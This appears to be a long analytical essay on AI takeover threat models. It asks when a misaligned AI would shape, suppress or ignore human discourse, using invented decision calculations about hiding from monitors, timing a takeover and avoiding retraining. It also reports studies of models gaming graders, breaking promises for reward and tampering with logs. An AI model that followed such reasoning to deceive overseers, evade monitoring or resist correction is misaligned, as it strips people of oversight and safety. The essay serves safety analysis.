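AI needed people least for building more AI. By late 2026 AI systems wrote most of the code at the leading companies and did a growing share of the research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company had a "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured public models' time horizon, which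 is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the models complete in half of attempts. It had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis, allowing for more uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, though the time horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of about two.

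AI did worse at work that is messy or hard to score. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finished, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving running trained models. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A success rate of one in two is good enough for research if somebody checks the results and discards the failures, but it is far too low for running a power station.

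Physical work was a much bigger gap. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, described what AI systems would have to do for themselves if everyone died. Just to keep running, they would need robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power plants. Factories were producing thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but the robots weren't very useful. In Asterisk, Cotra attributes this mainly to their brains, which are improving quickly. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who debated the question with her, thinks their bodies are also far behind. They lack the touch and fine control of a human hand, and a robot couldn't replace a worker if it had to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow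 motor.

AI also needs people's permission. In general, an AI system can't own a data centre or sign a contract for electricity, so a person or a company has to do it. OpenAI says its people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. A legislature or a board can withdraw this permission just by voting, and public debate affects this form of dependence more directly than any other.

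Some of these needs give people more leverage than others. If grid operators cut the power, the freight system would stop within seconds, or within days if its data centres had backup generators. A strike at every chip factory would have little effect at first, because the system's existing chips would keep working for years. A misaligned AI in a hurry would therefore have much more reason to care what grid operators were saying than what chip engineers were, though one that planned to expand for decades would need both groups.

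### How fast the rest could go

Some forecasts became much shorter in November 2026, after METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing the research. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

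Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded by forecasting that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They use the term to mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028. Under their own model, an acceleration as large as the one they inferred from METR's report had less than a 4% chance, so they were correcting a large error, and they acknowledged that they had not worked out its cause.

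There are good reasons to expect a slower pace. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model it tested in September, could fully automate AI research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of how long a task AI could handle at an 80% success rate with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. But Anthropic may simply be ahead of both companies, as some of Naam's critics reply. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he used to, but he is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of chips for experiments could still hold it back.

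These forecasts all concern thinking, and forecasts for physical work vary even more. Cotra thinks AI that could survive and grow without people is more likely than not to arrive within ten years, and might arrive within five. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10–20% chance that it never does. He bases this partly on delivery robots, which worked well when he saw them on a university campus six years earlier but still aren't everywhere. He also points out that a chip factory depends on knowledge nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks left behind. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge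 because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out the rest by trial and error.

In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist Kaveh (2026) objects more broadly to fast timetables. Kaveh thinks people who predict extinction treat the world like a chessboard, where the better player always finds a way to win, and argues that hauling enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation takes a long time however clever the planner is. This objection is strongest for mines, ships and steel, and weaker if a superintelligence could invent tiny self-copying machines and skip most of heavy industry, a possibility Cotra takes seriously.

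Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people an AI would need once robots could do most of the work. Cotra suggests a few thousand might be enough. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because the last 1% of a job often needs somebody on site. If a mine in Chile supplies an essential mineral, someone in Chile has to be able to fix whatever the robots there can't.

How an AI would treat human discourse depends heavily on how many people it needs. If it needed 5,000 technicians, it could house them in one place, read everything they wrote and keep them away from everyone else, whose opinions it could then ignore. If it needed 50 million miners, electricians and engineers in dozens of countries, it would have to put up with families, unions, newspapers and elections. It would also need the workers to talk, because they couldn't do their jobs without communicating. Dependence on people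 therefore gives an AI a reason to interfere with discourse, but also makes crude interference more likely to disrupt the work it needs, which favours shaping over suppression.

Lee thinks that a decade or more before robots can replace people, an AI could in theory run an entire society by giving orders to workers who wear cameras and earpieces. He hopes that people would refuse, and an AI in that position would need to know whether they were going to.

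If Lifland and colleagues are right about when AI will outthink everyone, and Lee is right about how long robots will take, such an AI would appear in 2027 or 2028 and depend on people for its survival for decades afterward. This is reassuring about extinction, but it is the worst combination for public debate because it creates the longest period in which an AI can manage people while still needing them.

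### Routes that need people, and routes that don't

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research organisation Redwood Research, has described several ways in which AI might take over. An AI might invent technology that gave it overwhelming military power. It might persuade people to act wildly against their own interests, though Greenblatt isn't sure this is possible. It might build enough industry to survive on its own, and then kill nearly everyone. Or countries competing with each other might build robot armies and lose control of them.

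The route that Greenblatt thinks may be most plausible requires hardly any aggression. The AI cures diseases, runs factories well and falsifies the safety experiments that would have exposed it, and people give it more and more control because everything seems to be going well. It acts against them only if they become an obstacle, and by then they cannot resist. Such an AI might leave newspapers and parliaments alone for years while it deceived a few dozen safety researchers.

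Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, doubts that a rogue AI could overthrow governments by force, and criticises Cotra's suggestion that it could do so once armies depended on AI. If Steckler is right, a misaligned AI couldn't overpower people, but it could still use any method that works through their consent, and it would need that consent for longer. Steckler's argument therefore makes takeover seem less likely, but it doesn't suggest that an AI would leave public debate alone.

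### An illustration of when interference pays

The earlier formula compared the benefit of interfering with its cost. It left out the possibility that people would notice, which for a system that depends on them may be the largest cost of all. A slightly longer calculation includes it. Let

- q be the chance that people stop the system if it leaves discourse alone (the letter had another meaning in the earlier formula),
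- r be the share of that chance that interference removes,
- d be the chance that people notice the interference,
- h be the extra chance that they stop the system if they do notice, and
- c be the cost of interfering, in the same units, so that c = 0.01 means the system would give up one percentage point of its chance of success to avoid the expense.

Interference pays if

q × r > d × h + c.

The table uses invented numbers to show how the answer can change while the system's goal stays the same.

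| Situation | q | r | d | h | c | Net gain from interfering | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden phase | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.01 | −0.06 | Stay quiet |
| Open contest | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 | +0.14 | Interfere |
| Secure control | 0.001 | 0.90 | any | 0 | 0.002 | −0.0011 | Ignore people |
| Secure control, but people might build a rival AI | 0.01 | 0.90 | any | 0 | 0.002 | +0.007 | Suppress |

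In the hidden phase, nobody yet suspects the freight system, but there is a 40% chance that somebody will find it out and have it switched off. The system could cut that chance to 30% by quietly deleting awkward questions from the company's message boards. However, there is a 30% chance that an engineer would notice the deletions, and an AI that deletes questions about itself looks so alarming that the chance of a shutdown would then rise by 50 percentage points. That risk adds 15 points on average, more than the 10 points the deletions remove, so the system does better to leave the message boards alone.

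Even a skilled system could face a 30% chance of discovery, because small risks add up. If each deletion had only a 2% chance of exposing the system, 18 deletions would together have about a 30% chance of doing so.

Once the engineers have published their logs, the same system with the same 40% risk has more to gain from interference, since delaying messages between grid operators and police might halve the chance that they act in time. People are more likely to notice interference because they are looking for it, but noticing makes less difference because they already distrust the system. Overall, the system gains 20 points from interfering and loses 6.

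In the third case, the system controls the power stations and the chip factories, and people have a one in a thousand chance of stopping it. Reading and blocking what they say would remove nine-tenths of that risk, but the effort would outweigh the benefit to the system. In the last case, people have a 1% chance of building a rival AI if they can talk freely, so suppression is worthwhile again.

With these values of r and c, a secure system would ignore people only if their chance of stopping it was below about 0.2%, or one in 450 (c ÷ r). If monitoring took a tenth of the resources, the limit would fall to about one in 4,500, and the system in the third case would start suppressing people who had only a one in a thousand chance of hurting it. The calculation therefore predicts that a system would ignore people when attracting attention is too risky or when it is almost perfectly safe, and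 would interfere with them in between.

The result for the hidden phase is the least secure. The deletions would benefit the system if the chance of discovery fell from 30% to below 18%. They would also benefit it if it thought it had a 70% chance of being shut down anyway, since it would then have less to lose. The result also depends on the kind of interference. If the directors realised that the system had sent them a slanted but defensible forecast, they would be annoyed but would probably not switch anything off. With h at 0.05 instead of 0.50, the same reduction in risk gives a net gain of 7.5 points. A hidden system therefore has much less reason to avoid persuasion than censorship, provided that the persuasion looks like ordinary work.

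### Staying quiet as a strategy

Staying quiet is attractive to the system if waiting strengthens its position. If people aren't arguing about AI, it doesn't need to win them over. Each year that they trust it, they may build more robots, automate more power stations and give it more authority, and their chance of stopping it falls without any interference.

Waiting also has risks. Greenblatt says an AI might act early because it worries about other AIs, expects people to become better at controlling it, or is simply impatient. The risk from other AIs is serious for today's systems, because companies replace these systems so often, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

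Suppose an AI has a 55% chance of taking control if it acts now and a 95% chance if it waits two years. Waiting is better only if the chance that its developer replaces it in the meantime is below 42% (1 − 0.55 ÷ 0.95). With a 30% chance of replacement each year, it would have only a 49% chance of lasting two years, so it would do better to act now. An AI that expected its successor to share its goals would not need to act before it was replaced, and could stay quiet indefinitely. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 avoids this time pressure by designing its own successor.

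Developers can make waiting less attractive to a misaligned system by improving safety research faster than AI improves. The system's chances would then get worse every month, and it would have to choose between acting early, when people might still catch it, and doing useful work until they discover that it is misaligned. Greenblatt considers this one of the better hopes, since a failed early attempt would show people the danger. But it might show them less than he would like, because he expects many people to explain away even a caught escape attempt as a quirk of one company's software.

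In the calculation, better monitoring also raises d, the chance that people notice interference, which gives a hidden system more reason to leave their conversations alone. If those conversations stay free, people keep more of their 40% chance of discovering the system. The same monitoring would help much less in an open contest, where the system has less to lose from discovery.

A system could also behave this way without calculating anything. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Karnofsky points out that developers who rate an AI's answers sometimes mark down a true one because they are mistaken. Such training rewards shaping that is very hard to notice, because the people who would have to notice it are the ones it affects.

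### Shaping, suppressing or killing people

The system could lower the risk from people by changing what they want, stopping them from acting together, or killing them. Killing everyone would permanently eliminate their chance of stopping it. But a system that still needs people would also destroy itself by doing so, as AI Impacts points out, because people run the power plants.

The open contest in the table gives a rough idea of how self-sufficient an AI would have to be before killing everyone was a better option than interfering with discourse. If the AI leaves discourse alone, it has a 60% chance of avoiding shutdown, and interfering adds 14 points, bringing the chance to 74%. Killing everyone would remove all resistance but leave some chance, k, that the machines would break down without people to maintain them. Even if the killing was certain to succeed and had no other drawbacks,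 it would be better than interference only if k was below 26%. On Lee's view of robots, k would be close to 100% for decades.

*KILL ALL HUMANS...and then what?*, an interactive toy model, follows the same problem over time. It tracks human industry (H), machine industry (M) and working computers (C), each on a scale from 0 to 1. Machine industry changes according to

dM/dt = r<sub>M</sub> × C × S(H, M) × (1 − M) − δ<sub>M</sub> × M,

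where r<sub>M</sub> is how fast the AI can build, S is the industrial support it gets from people and machines together, and δ<sub>M</sub> is how fast machines wear out. Computers depend on S as well. If the AI damages human industry while M is still small, S falls, the computers fail, and machine industry wears out faster than anything can replace it. People and AI then collapse together. To avoid this, the AI has to hold back until its own industry is mature, a setting that the model calls "strategic delay". The parameters are illustrative, so the model can't tell us how long the delay would be.

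Some people think an AI could survive with much less industry than this. They argue that a single capable system with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots could scavenge chips and panels from an empty world and copy itself without a power grid. Sceptics reply that the first systems able to do this will probably need far more electricity than a few panels provide, and that the grid would fail within days without people to run it. The answer depends on how much computing power a very capable AI needs, and that amount may fall quickly. A system that was unsure would be taking an enormous gamble if it tried to do without people, and it could avoid that by waiting.

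Until an AI can manage without people, its real choice is between shaping human discourse and suppressing it. Shaping keeps people such as drivers and electricians working. If it succeeds, it also removes their wish to resist, so the AI doesn't have to watch for the next attempt. Suppression works quickly, even on people who can't be won over, but it angers them and disrupts the work the AI needs from them. This is another reason to expect an AI that depends on millions of people to rely mostly on shaping and keep suppression for emergencies and a few dangerous individuals. How well shaping could work depends on how persuasive AI becomes.

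Once the AI is self-sufficient, killing people and suppressing them become much closer in value to it. In the last row of the table, suppression gives a total loss of 0.003, with 0.001 from the remaining risk and 0.002 from carrying it out. Killing everyone would be better for the AI only if its combined loss from carrying out the killing, the risk of failure and the deaths themselves were below 0.003. Because the margin is so small, even a very slight interest in keeping people alive could make killing the worse option.

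### Several AIs that each want human allies

The calculation leaves out a lot. It treats interference as one decision, although a real campaign would involve thousands, and the system could learn from each. It assumes the system knows the probabilities, though a wrong guess about public anger could ruin the system. It also assumes there is only one AI. Several companies have powerful systems, and if more than one system were misaligned, each might seek human support against the others.

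Suppose a second AI runs the ports and competes with the freight system for chips and electricity. If the freight system starts blocking drivers' messages, the port system is able to notice and has a reason to tell everyone. Suppose this raises the chance of discovery in the open contest from 50% to 90%, and the port system also helps people respond, which raises h from 0.10 to 0.30. The freight system's 14-point gain from interfering then becomes an 8-point loss. Such competition could protect public debate better than a law, because the rival AI would benefit from exposing interference.

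It could also give people bargaining power out of proportion to their strength. Suppose two AIs each control 45% of the world's computing power, people control the other 10%, and any majority can impose its will. Any two of the three form a majority, so the people's 10% is worth as much as either AI's 45%. Each AI then has a reason to seek people's support with medicine, money and flattering attention, and perhaps with accurate information about the other AI.

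In the same example, people could easily lose that position. If one AI's share grows to 51%, nobody needs the people's 10%. The two AIs can also form a majority together, as they do in *AI 2027*, and leave people out. They might keep such a deal more easily than people would if each could inspect the other's code, or less easily if each expected the other to cheat.

Rivalry doesn't guarantee honest debate even while it lasts. Each AI would want people to hear about its rival's crimes but not its own. If one ran Europe's phone network and the other ran Asia's, each could censor its own region, where its rival couldn't easily see, and broadcast accusations into the other. Something similar happened to countries that both superpowers courted during the Cold War. Egypt got Soviet money for the Aswan High Dam after the United States withdrew its offer in 1956, and the competition brought many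 poorer countries aid they would not otherwise have had, along with propaganda, bribes and coups.

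## What the system's goals say about people

Once an AI system no longer depends on people, its treatment of human discourse depends mostly on its goals. Suppose two freight systems have the same abilities, and each controls every power station and chip factory. One has the goal of computing digits of pi, and the other has the goal of getting high ratings from its customers. The first can ignore what people say, but the second may still have to take account of what its customers think, long after they lost the power to switch it off. There is a lot of disagreement about which goals training will produce.

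### Goals that leave people out

A system can do well in training whatever its ultimate goal, as long as doing well serves that goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible in the distant future. Its developers would see only a good assistant, because the AI has a reason to perform well on any task they set. They deploy models that perform well, and a deployed model can work towards paperclips.

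The goal could be less strange than this. Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), suggests that a model might keep drives that helped it early in training, such as a drive to finish certain tasks quickly. The freight system might end up with the goal of moving lorries fast, whether or not anybody needed their cargo.

People matter to such a system only because they can help it or get in its way. It would therefore interfere with what they say only when doing so advanced its goals.

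### Goals about ratings and approval

A goal of pleasing people is easier to explain, because developers reward models for answers that people like. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Karnofsky compares two rules that a model could learn, answering honestly and giving whatever answer the judge will think is correct. If the judge is right about 95% of questions, the honest rule earns a good rating 95% of the time and the judge-pleasing rule earns one every time. Training then favours the judge-pleasing rule, although nobody wanted it and the two rules differ on only 5% of questions.

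Cotra's essay develops this into a story about a company, Magma, that uses human ratings to train a model called Alex on many kinds of work. Alex knows that it is a model in training and understands what its raters believe, so it "plays the training game", doing whatever will look best to them. Cotra suggests that if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would probably have earned more reward by hiding or softening its knowledge that the Earth goes round the Sun than by reporting it. More thoughtful raters would not remove the problem, because Alex would learn their weaknesses too. Cotra assumes that Magma takes only basic precautions.

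In 2022 this was a thought experiment, but researchers can now measure something like it. For *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different points in training, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

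A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it had read that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it had read that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. So the grader's preferences influenced the model more as training went on, and much more than the leadership's preferences did. The tests mainly covered coding, and a model may behave differently in conversation. They also can't distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid retraining.

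Teaching a model good values first might not prevent this. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught a small open model a set of rules that included avoiding serious harm. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 rounds, it gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for a model that had never been taught the rules. After 120 rounds, there was almost no difference. The model that had been taught the rules produced an argument that they did not apply before 92% of its harmful answers, for example because a home-made blade was only a small weapon. A freight system taught never to silence people might similarly conclude that delaying a message until after the vote did not count as silencing them.

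*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also spent days trying to trick their scorer into accepting cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. That scorer was a program, as was the grader in the o3 experiment, so the evidence so far shows models trying to satisfy whatever scores them, which is different from seeking people's approval. If programs come to do most of the scoring, a model could strongly pursue a high score with very little interest in what people think.

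### Managing the raters or seizing the channel

Cotra points out that "maximise reward" could mean several things to a system powerful enough to choose among them. Suppose the freight system's score comes from 200 hospital and warehouse managers, who each rate it out of ten every month.

If a misaligned AI wants a high number in the company's database, it can seize the database, enter a ten for every month and defend the building. It then has no use for the managers, and no reason to care what they or anyone else says about it, unless people are planning to retake the building.

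If the system's goal is for the managers themselves to enter the tens, it could take them hostage. They could hate the system and tell each other so, as long as they kept entering tens. The rest of the public would matter to the system only because they might try to rescue the managers.

If the system wants the managers to believe that it is doing a good job, threats won't work. It has to control everything they learn about its performance. Cotra compares this to *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who doesn't know that his home town is a television set. The system could fake the delivery reports, but a manager's sister might mention that her hospital had run out of insulin. If each of the 200 managers had a 1% chance of learning the truth in any month, an average of two would find out in the first month. The system would also have to control what the managers' relatives said, or cut the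 managers off from everyone else. Cotra also mentions drugs, brain surgery and killing the people who are hardest to fool.

Ordinary training can't easily determine which of these three goals the system has. While people are in control, a satisfied manager enters a ten and the database records it, so pursuing any of the goals earns the same reward. The goals lead to different behavior only when the system is strong enough to achieve one without the others, and by then its developers may be unable to correct it.

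A system whose goal was to hold people's attention, perhaps because the company had trained it on how much time they spent using it, would have a reason to keep them talking rather than silence them. It would serve that goal best if they talked to it and kept returning to the subjects that held them longest. Such a system might prolong political arguments and never censor them.

Even a system that wants ratings from people has to decide whether to rely on people to give them. Alex Mallen's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (Redwood Research, 2026) uses the term "fitness-seekers" for AIs that mainly want to do well in training and evaluation. Mallen notes that many of them would be easy to satisfy, since a developer gives up almost nothing by awarding a high score. But developers are unpredictable, especially while AI is upsetting the balance of power between countries. Mallen expects that a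 sufficiently capable system would eventually find it more reliable to take the score by force than to keep earning it.

Public debate is one reason people are an unreliable source of high ratings. If newspapers reported that the managers' ratings were absurdly high, the company might hire stricter raters. A system that still depended on the managers would have a reason to stop the story, but it could let the story run once it controlled the ratings database. A system that sought only ratings would therefore manage public opinion for as long as that was safer than seizing the database. If only sincere approval satisfied the system, it would have to control what people think, and it might manage opinion permanently.

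How far ahead the system looks also affects whether it would try to shape discourse. A chatbot that cares only about the rating of its current answer has a reason to flatter the reader but none to spend a year influencing an election. If its score depended on the company's profits over ten years, it might have a reason to influence the election too. Mallen adds that a short-sighted system has little loyalty to its own copies and would report another copy's misconduct if it expected a reward. That would make a secret campaign harder to run. However, a more ambitious AI could persuade it to stay silent by promising it high scores after a takeover, a promise that would take very few resources to keep.

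Finally, a desire for approval protects people only if the system wants approval from them in particular. The approval may not have to come from anyone now alive. The AI in *AI 2027* ends up getting it from creatures it has bred.

### Goals of keeping its own values or freedom

Almost any goal gives a system an instrumental reason to avoid being changed, but a system could also want this for its own sake. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Mallen describes how developers could create such a system by accident. They might run an "honest test", in which they give a model real control over its own reward on an isolated computer, tell it so, and watch what it does. A model that wants only reward will set it to the maximum, even if the developers then won't deploy it. If they train the model not to do this, they may get one that leaves its reward alone because it wants to stay in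 use. Mallen calls this an influence-seeker. Cotra likewise expects that punishing a model for a failed attempt to gain control would teach it to be patient.

An influence-seeker would pay most attention to what people said about changing it. The freight system could ignore a newspaper article that called it a menace but proposed nothing. An admiring article that proposed an improved version would be more dangerous to it. Before anyone suspected the system, it would have reason to make people fond of its current version, as many users were of GPT-4o. In an open conflict with people, it would try hardest to silence the engineers who knew how to retrain it and the officials who could order them to.

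After a takeover, a misaligned AI might need only to guard its own computers. People could then criticise it freely, since criticism could not change it. It would still have a reason to watch anyone who might break into those computers or build a competing AI.

Mallen mentions a related goal, suggested by the researcher Sam Marks, that may be more natural. A model might want above all for things to look good to its developers, so that they never notice anything they would want to fix. Such a model would have a reason to manage what a few dozen people saw and heard for as long as they could retrain it, and perhaps longer if it valued the appearance for its own sake.

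### Limited goals

Most training tasks end, and a system that learns to pursue its current task may have no goals beyond it. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) distinguish open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, from closed-ended ones, such as having fun tonight. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin doubts that extreme power would help an AI reach its goals any better than moderate power would. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that it would help with many open-ended goals, and that companies have strong incentives to build systems with such goals. A capable AI could also seek power on the side while using more direct methods.

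Suppose a system would get nothing from a failed takeover. If it has a limited goal and a 99% chance of getting everything it wants by cooperating with people, a takeover is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 99%. If it has an open-ended goal, cooperating might get it only a thousandth of what a successful takeover would. If it values what it gets in proportion to the amount, it should then prefer a takeover with any chance of success above 0.1%.

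This is why Mallen suggests deals, in which developers give a system most of what it wants for as long as it appears to behave. If the freight system wanted only a good score this month, the company could promise it one, and the system would lose most of its reason to influence legislators. But it would still care whether people kept the promise. If parliament debated a ban on rewarding misaligned AIs, and the chance that the company would keep its promise fell from 99% to 70%, a takeover with a 75% chance of success would become attractive, though lobbying against the ban would be easier.

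A system that starts with a limited goal may also not keep it. Mallen worries that one copy might adopt a more ambitious goal during a difficult task and pass it to other copies through shared memory or messages. A long-term goal gives a system a reason to preserve that goal in future copies, while a goal like "score well on this task" does not. The ambitious goal could therefore spread even if it began in one copy out of thousands.

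### Whether slight concern would save people

A system might also care about people a little. Cotra thinks a desire to help is more likely than a random goal like making paperclips, because helpfulness earns reward early in training. But once models understand how their developers score them, a helpful model and a selfish one both have to behave in whatever way scores best, so nobody can tell them apart by their behaviour.

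Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that an AI with no concern for people would kill them. Even if it could get far more energy from the Sun than from living things on Earth, it could take both. In reply to people who expect the AI to care at least slightly, he argues that getting a very capable AI to care even that much is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

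Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments. He estimated that killing everyone would increase a powerful AI's resources by only about one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. The main drawback of sparing people would be a delay, probably of around a month, while the AI expanded its industry without wrecking the planet. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people would happily spend more than that on many things, including the good treatment of fictional characters. Even a very weak preference about people could therefore decide whether they lived. Christiano also thinks preferences form so messily that nobody can be confident an AI would have none about the civilisation that made it.

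Yudkowsky's comparison of sunlight with Bernard Arnault's fortune uses similar arithmetic to reach the opposite conclusion. To see why both are possible, let V be the value the AI puts on everything it could otherwise obtain, ε the share of that value it loses by sparing people, and w the value it puts on their survival. It spares them if

w > ε × V.

If ε is a billionth, w can be very small compared with V. But if the AI could reach a billion galaxies, a billionth of that is still a whole galaxy, with perhaps a hundred billion stars. An AI that valued each additional galaxy as much as the last would have to care more about people than about anything it could do with that galaxy. If additional galaxies were worth less and less to it, as additional money is to most people, a weak preference would be enough. Christiano's argument is therefore much stronger for AIs that can have nearly enough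 of what they want.

Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care about something resembling humans, but expected it to build an improved version instead of keeping the originals. People who preserved a wilderness might likewise alter it to stop the animals suffering. A commenter on a later essay by Greenblatt expected the AI to run simple simulated people who praised its work all day.

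In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive at about 85%. This included the possibility that somebody else, such as an alien civilisation, would reward it for doing so. He gave a 20% chance that a small motivation would not be enough. The AI might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay, or it might be racing other AIs. It might also never get round to saving people, as often happens with minor priorities in large organisations. And an AI with a real but weak concern for people might still kill billions of them to win, because losing would be far worse for it than a month's delay. Greenblatt estimated that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction.

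The commenter who expected simulated people put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. Nobody has measured anything that could settle the disagreement. The experiment by Khursheed and colleagues gives some reason for pessimism, because their model nominally kept its rule against harm but found exceptions to it. But the model also kept some of what it had learned, and Greenblatt's argument requires only that a little concern remain.

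### What survivors could say

An AI that spared people would still have to stop them from building a rival, and Soares thinks killing them would be much easier than monitoring them that closely. Another commenter replied that a powerful AI could assign several superintelligent police officers to each person, and that this would not take much energy compared with what the person's body uses. If so, sparing people would take few resources partly because monitoring them would take few, and the people most hopeful about survival may be describing a world without private conversation.

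An AI that supervised human discussion might leave most subjects alone. People could argue about religion, insult the AI and hold elections for any remaining offices, but they could not discuss how to build a competing AI or organise to take back a power station. The ban could extend to computer science, chip design and parts of mathematics, since the AI would treat these as suspicious, though an AI that controlled every chip factory could relax it.

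The most hopeful possibility, suggested by a commenter, is that AIs trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI would not create people if there were none, but it would avoid harming those who already existed. It would have a reason to leave both their bodies and their conversations alone, at least until they threatened it.

An AI that cared less about people might keep them only as uploads, simulations of their brains running on computers. Greenblatt estimates that this might take about a trillionth of the AI's eventual resources, while keeping people alive in their bodies would take under a billionth. An AI that cared only enough to keep uploads could read or alter everything they said, and perhaps everything they thought. Greenblatt also considers an AI that rewires people's brains so that they strongly approve of it, and counts this as death.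 Those people could speak uncensored, but no one could learn from their words what they had wanted before.

An AI that cared more about people would not necessarily allow them freer speech. One that cared only about keeping them alive might let them make each other miserable, while one that cared about their happiness might remove distressing news and separate people who argued. To protect discourse, an AI would have to value people's ability to decide for themselves, a more specific goal than wanting them to live or be happy.

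The table shows how a system with each type of goal would most likely act, assuming the systems are equally capable. "Disputed" marks cells where informed people disagree about what the system would do, or where the answer depends on an unsettled detail of the goal.

| Goal | Before anyone suspects the system | During an open contest | Once its control is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something unrelated to people | Neglect, apart from persuasion that looks like ordinary work | Shaping, with suppression in emergencies | Neglect, probably fatal, or suppression if people could build a rival (disputed) |
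| A high recorded score | Flattering raters and hiding faults from them | Seizing the record and obstructing anyone who could take it back | Neglect, except of plans to retake the record |
| People's approval or attention | Flattery, and control of what raters hear | Shaping, because silencing people does not win them over | Permanent shaping, or a new audience that always approves (disputed) |
| Keeping its own values or freedom | Winning affection and hiding anything that might lead to retraining | Suppressing plans to retrain or replace it | Neglect of most speech, with surveillance of anyone who could alter it |
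| Something limited and easily supplied | Cooperation while people keep supplying it (disputed) | Bargaining, then interference if people seem unreliable (disputed) | Guarding its supply and neglecting other speech |
| Mostly something else, with slight concern for people | Neglect, apart from persuasion that looks like ordinary work | Shaping, with less violence where restraint is cheap (disputed) | Sparing people but supervising what they say (disputed) |

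## How persuasive AI systems are

Most of the systems in the table would try to shape human discourse at some stage, and how much they gained would depend on how persuasive they were. Researchers test persuasiveness by having AI systems argue with people and measuring how much the people change their minds. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling et al., 2025) pooled seven early studies and found that models and humans were about equally persuasive on average, although the results varied a lot with the setting. Newer models have since beaten champion debaters in text conversations, but there is little sign that AI is changing minds as much elsewhere.

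### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments, published in *Science* as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They recruited 76,977 adults in Britain and tested 19 models on 707 political issues. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model arguing for it, and then rated it again. The researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

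Conversations with the leading models shifted people's views by about 10 points. A 200-word message written by the same kind of model shifted them by only 6 or 7 points, so conversation itself made a large difference. About 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

Tailoring arguments to each person, which many people worry will make AI persuasive, added less than half a point on average. The researchers tried several methods, including training models on people's age, politics and stated reasons for their views. Larger models were more persuasive, but a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added only about 1.6 points.

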